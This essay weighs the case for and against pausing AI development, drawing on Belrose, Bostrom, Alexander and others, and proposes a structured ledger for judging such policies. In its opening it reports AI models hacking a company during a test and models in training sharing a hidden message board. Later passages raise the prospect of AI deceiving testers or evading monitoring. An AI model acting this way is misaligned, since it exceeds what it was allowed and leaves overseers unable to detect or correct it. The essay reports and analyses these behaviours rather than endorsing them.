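*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a smaller incident that had already happened, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it emerged only afterwards that models in training had had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

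In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the best-known case against a pause in that year's debate, Nora Belrose argued that developers already controlled their models well and that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against extending this confidence to stronger models. But people did discover them, and an opponent of a pause can argue that developers learn most by finding and fixing such failures while they are small.

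Opponents of strict rules can also take the danger seriously. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025), Ball says he thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and calls AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". He still opposes regulating AI for now, because he thinks democratic governments should mostly react to problems rather than anticipate them.

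The companies' warnings are evidence of danger, but the companies' motives are mixed. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown might well protect whichever company is ahead, but that does not explain why its competitors agreed. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, also has mixed motives because he sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Endorsements also commit companies to little until they give something up. OpenAI had at least said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

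### Whether safety research would progress

Belrose argued that safety researchers need powerful models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she thinks much of the theory they produced was misleading. She granted that they would do some good work during a pause. On the other side, the few alignment researchers Alexander had asked said that GPT-4 still gave them plenty to do.

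Her objection has weakened over time, because researchers would now spend a pause studying far more capable models than GPT-4. It is still relevant to *when* to pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely, because they could then examine the real system and use it to help with the research. He suggests the fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid progress. A pause that ended before developers built AGI would miss this period.

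Waiting for that stage works only if developers can recognise it, have enough of a lead to stop, and can study the system safely. Alexander points out that a sufficiently powerful AI might deceive its testers or do harm from inside a test environment, in which case the best time for research would also be one of the most dangerous.

### A sudden jump at the end

If chips keep improving while companies are barred from training larger models, AI could advance abruptly when the pause ends. People would then have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

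At that rate, though, a six-month pause would add only about 15 per cent, and a two-year pause about 74 per cent. The jump might be larger, because companies could also stockpile chips and save money. This is a strong objection to a long pause that ends all at once, but a weak one to a short pause.

Manheim replied that nobody in the debate was proposing to stop temporarily and then remove all limits, and that governments could lift restrictions in stages or restrict chips as well. Belrose doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule, especially if other countries were catching up. They disagree about how governments behave, and both could be right about the technology.

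### Rivals and enforcement

A pause in one country may let another take the lead. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the debate teacher Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks Amodei claims more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he demonstrates. Military domination also depends on factories, energy and allies, so a slightly better model does not automatically bring it.

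Bauschard also notices a tension in Amodei's position. If AI may escape human control, the country that builds it first may not be able to control it. The argument for beating China is strongest if AI is both powerful and obedient, but then there is less reason to slow down for fear of losing control. Amodei could answer that control comes in degrees and that he trusts careful companies to achieve more of it.

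Keeping ahead of China might give American companies time to be careful. Anthropic wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments on safety. Blocking sales could make coordination harder, since China may be less willing to cooperate with countries trying to hold it back.

Under Belrose's essay, a commenter, Gerald Monroe, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no country had given up a powerful and profitable technology in the last 150 years. Manheim named CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer, and human cloning, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe meant. He also pointed to treaties that limited nuclear weapons. Monroe replied that those treaties came after the great powers had built huge arsenals. Monroe also conceded that a pause might be the best thing humanity could do, though he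 saw no sign that it would happen.

Monroe also argued that people could contain a rogue superintelligence, because it would need enormous computers and governments could track where they were. If so, a pause would also be easier to enforce. Easier containment weakens the case for a pause, while easier enforcement strengthens it, so this example is a good test of whether someone has followed a belief about computers to both of its conclusions.

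There is a little new evidence that outsiders can inspect AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. This does not show that inspectors could find a secret government project. But as Alexander says, doubts about China are no reason to refuse to negotiate, since a country can decline to sign a treaty that too few others have joined.

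### Benefits forgone

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He has a commercial reason to promise large benefits, but he did not play them down when he began arguing for a slowdown.

Bostrom tries to weigh such benefits against the danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence could raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 per cent (since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40).

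Delay is a third choice. It gives researchers time to reduce the risk, while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe from launching now, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the yearly risk with it (1 in 1,400). The best delay is zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some results.

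| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A person's view of how productive safety research is does not determine whether they should want a long pause. If the research is nearly useless, waiting achieves little, and if it progresses very quickly, a short pause is enough.

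The formula overstates the deaths caused by short delays. A 1 in 40 risk of death each year would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. People with an average of 40 years left mostly die decades from now, not at a steady rate. Using the actual death rate would lengthen the eight-month delay in the table to several years.

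In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of the new paper, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people was correct. He adds in the paper that new treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait, though he does not estimate how likely such treatments are.

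In the end Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, but he says his analysis does not imply any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could backfire and only a couple of incidental benefits of campaigning for one, but comparing those numbers would be misleading because his calculations already include the main benefit of a pause, which is safer AI.

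Alexander is more explicit about having some beliefs that favour a pause and others that count against it. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent, but thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that, without AI, civilisation would collapse or be heading that way within a century. He was therefore willing to consider a short, carefully designed pause but worried about a permanent one.

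### Concentration of power

A worldwide pause might require a government powerful enough to police every country's computers. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent if such a pause worked. Alexander thinks this fear is silly, because the usual problem with treaties is that countries refuse to sign them or that they do not work. Bostrom raises a less extreme possibility, that governments would exempt their armed forces, which would move AI research into secret military programmes and make a coup easier.

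Continuing AI development could also concentrate power. Ball worries about AI companies becoming worth $50 trillion, and Belrose fears that a sudden jump in capability would give a handful of AI systems immense power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. These views are compatible with wanting a slowdown that the companies don't control.

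Belrose calls her opposition "disjunctive": she thinks a global pause would probably fail, and would be harmful if it succeeded. These claims are consistent, but the more confident she is that a pause would fail, the less the harm from a successful one adds to the overall risk. If a pause had a 5 per cent chance of working, a 35 per cent chance of tyranny in that case would add less than two percentage points to the risk. Most of her case would then have to depend on the harm done by failed or partial pauses.

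### Beliefs that are hard to combine

Some of the seven considerations are nearly unrelated. Knowing whether researchers need stronger models to make AI safe, for example, is almost no help in predicting whether China would sign a treaty. Others are linked in ways that make a one-sided package harder to defend. The table shows pairs of beliefs that support the same side but fit together poorly.

| Side | Belief | Other belief | What could reconcile them |
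|---|---|---|---|
| Against a pause | AI is too weak to be dangerous | Delay would cost millions of lives | AI is powerful enough to transform medicine but easy to control |
| Against a pause | Nobody could enforce a pause for long | Ten years of better chips would cause a huge jump | A pause could hold back training for years and then collapse |
| Against a pause | Rivals would carry on at full speed | AI would leap forward when the pause ended | Rivals would remain far behind |
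| For a pause | Very capable AI will arrive soon | Delay would cost little | AI would almost certainly be uncontrollable without the delay |
| For a pause | Governments cannot respond competently to AI | Governments could enforce a worldwide ban | A ban is much simpler than regulation |

The reconciling claims may be true. Someone who holds both of the beliefs listed in a row should be able to argue for the claim in the last column, and an opponent can ask for that argument without accusing anyone of bias.

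### Building a ledger

A list of considerations can help people check their own reasoning, as long as it concerns one specific policy. Manheim was surprised by how often opponents in the 2023 debate attacked something that supporters did not want. "A pause" might mean one company delaying a release or every country banning research for decades. Bostrom gives a more useful example, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

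People should write down their judgement of each consideration before deciding whether they support a pause. Otherwise their views may shift without their noticing, as the students' did in Holyoak and Simon's libel case. Written estimates would expose such a shift but not prevent it. A better method would be to have different people estimate the length of China's delay, the quality of inspections and the medical benefits, without telling them which answers would favour a pause.

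Considerations that depend on the same assumption need conditional estimates. For instance, the ledger should give one estimate of the lives lost to a delay if AI became very capable and another if it did not, then estimate the danger for the same two cases. This stops someone from assuming powerful AI when counting cures and weak AI when counting risks.

Each side should also name findings that would count against its position. The table below gives examples for a temporary suspension by the United States and China.

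| Consideration | Would trouble a supporter | Would trouble an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of continuing | More capable models repeatedly pass demanding safety tests | Models evade monitoring in ordinary use |
| Safety research | Methods that work on today's models fail on stronger ones | Those methods keep working |
| Sudden jump | Companies stockpile chips during the suspension | Extra chips produce only modest improvements |
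| Rivals | A third country quickly catches up | Other countries join voluntarily |
| Enforcement | Inspectors miss a large hidden data centre in a trial | Inspectors reliably find it |
| Benefits forgone | The newest models produce cures that older ones could not | Older models produce most of the new cures |
| Concentration of power | Officials use the inspections to monitor political opponents | An unregulated race leaves one company dominant |

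None of these findings alone would settle the matter. If a person can't think of any finding to put in her own column, or would explain away every finding in it, she has probably made up her mind in advance.

Finally, anyone who summarizes the opposing case should have an opponent check the summary. Belrose and Manheim argued at length over whether she had described his proposal fairly. He said she had attacked a "straw man", and she replied that she simply disagreed about what the proposal would lead to. Asking Manheim to approve a description of his proposal beforehand might have separated the misunderstanding from the disagreement.

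### The anti-debate and the evidence for such methods

The podcaster Liv Boeree has tried a format that includes some of these steps. In *Anti-Debate*, which she published in April 2026, Ball and AI 2027 author Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to markets and technology executives. They first debated in the usual way. Each then had to give the best version of the other's view and attack his own arguments. Finally, they looked for points of agreement and new solutions.

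Attacking one's own case in public demands more than conceding that the other side has a point, because the speaker has to find the weakness himself. The format has two limitations as a check for belief overkill. The speakers debate first, so they commit themselves before they consider the other side, and the question was too broad for them to judge one policy item by item. Ball and Kokotajlo had also both made substantial concessions before, so their willingness to make more would not show that the format works on people who concede nothing.

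Boeree calls the format experimental, and nobody seems to have compared it with an ordinary debate in a controlled study. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* describes an organiser's own trials. He thinks debaters avoid admitting mistakes because they worry about how they look to the audience, so he tried to protect their status with firmer moderation, including in a debate between Ball and the law professor Gabriel Weil. The trials were informal, but his explanation suggests that people should fill in a ledger privately before discussing it on stage.

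Some of the individual steps are better supported. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies of whether it deters crime. Participants still became more extreme when told to be fair and unbiased, but not when asked whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result. That question would be easy to add to a ledger, though the experiment tested only its immediate effect.

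Research on hiring supports judging items separately. A 1994 review by Michael McDaniel and colleagues found that structured interviews, which usually ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by fixed rules, predicted job performance better than unstructured ones (correlations of 0.44 and 0.33). It is uncertain how much of this advantage would carry over to forecasts about a pause, because employers eventually learn how well their hires perform, while those forecasts can't be checked for years.

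Having opponents check each other's summaries may improve understanding without producing much agreement, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. A ledger might have the same result, but two people could still learn from it that they disagree about inspections and not about the value of human life, which would tell them what evidence to look for.
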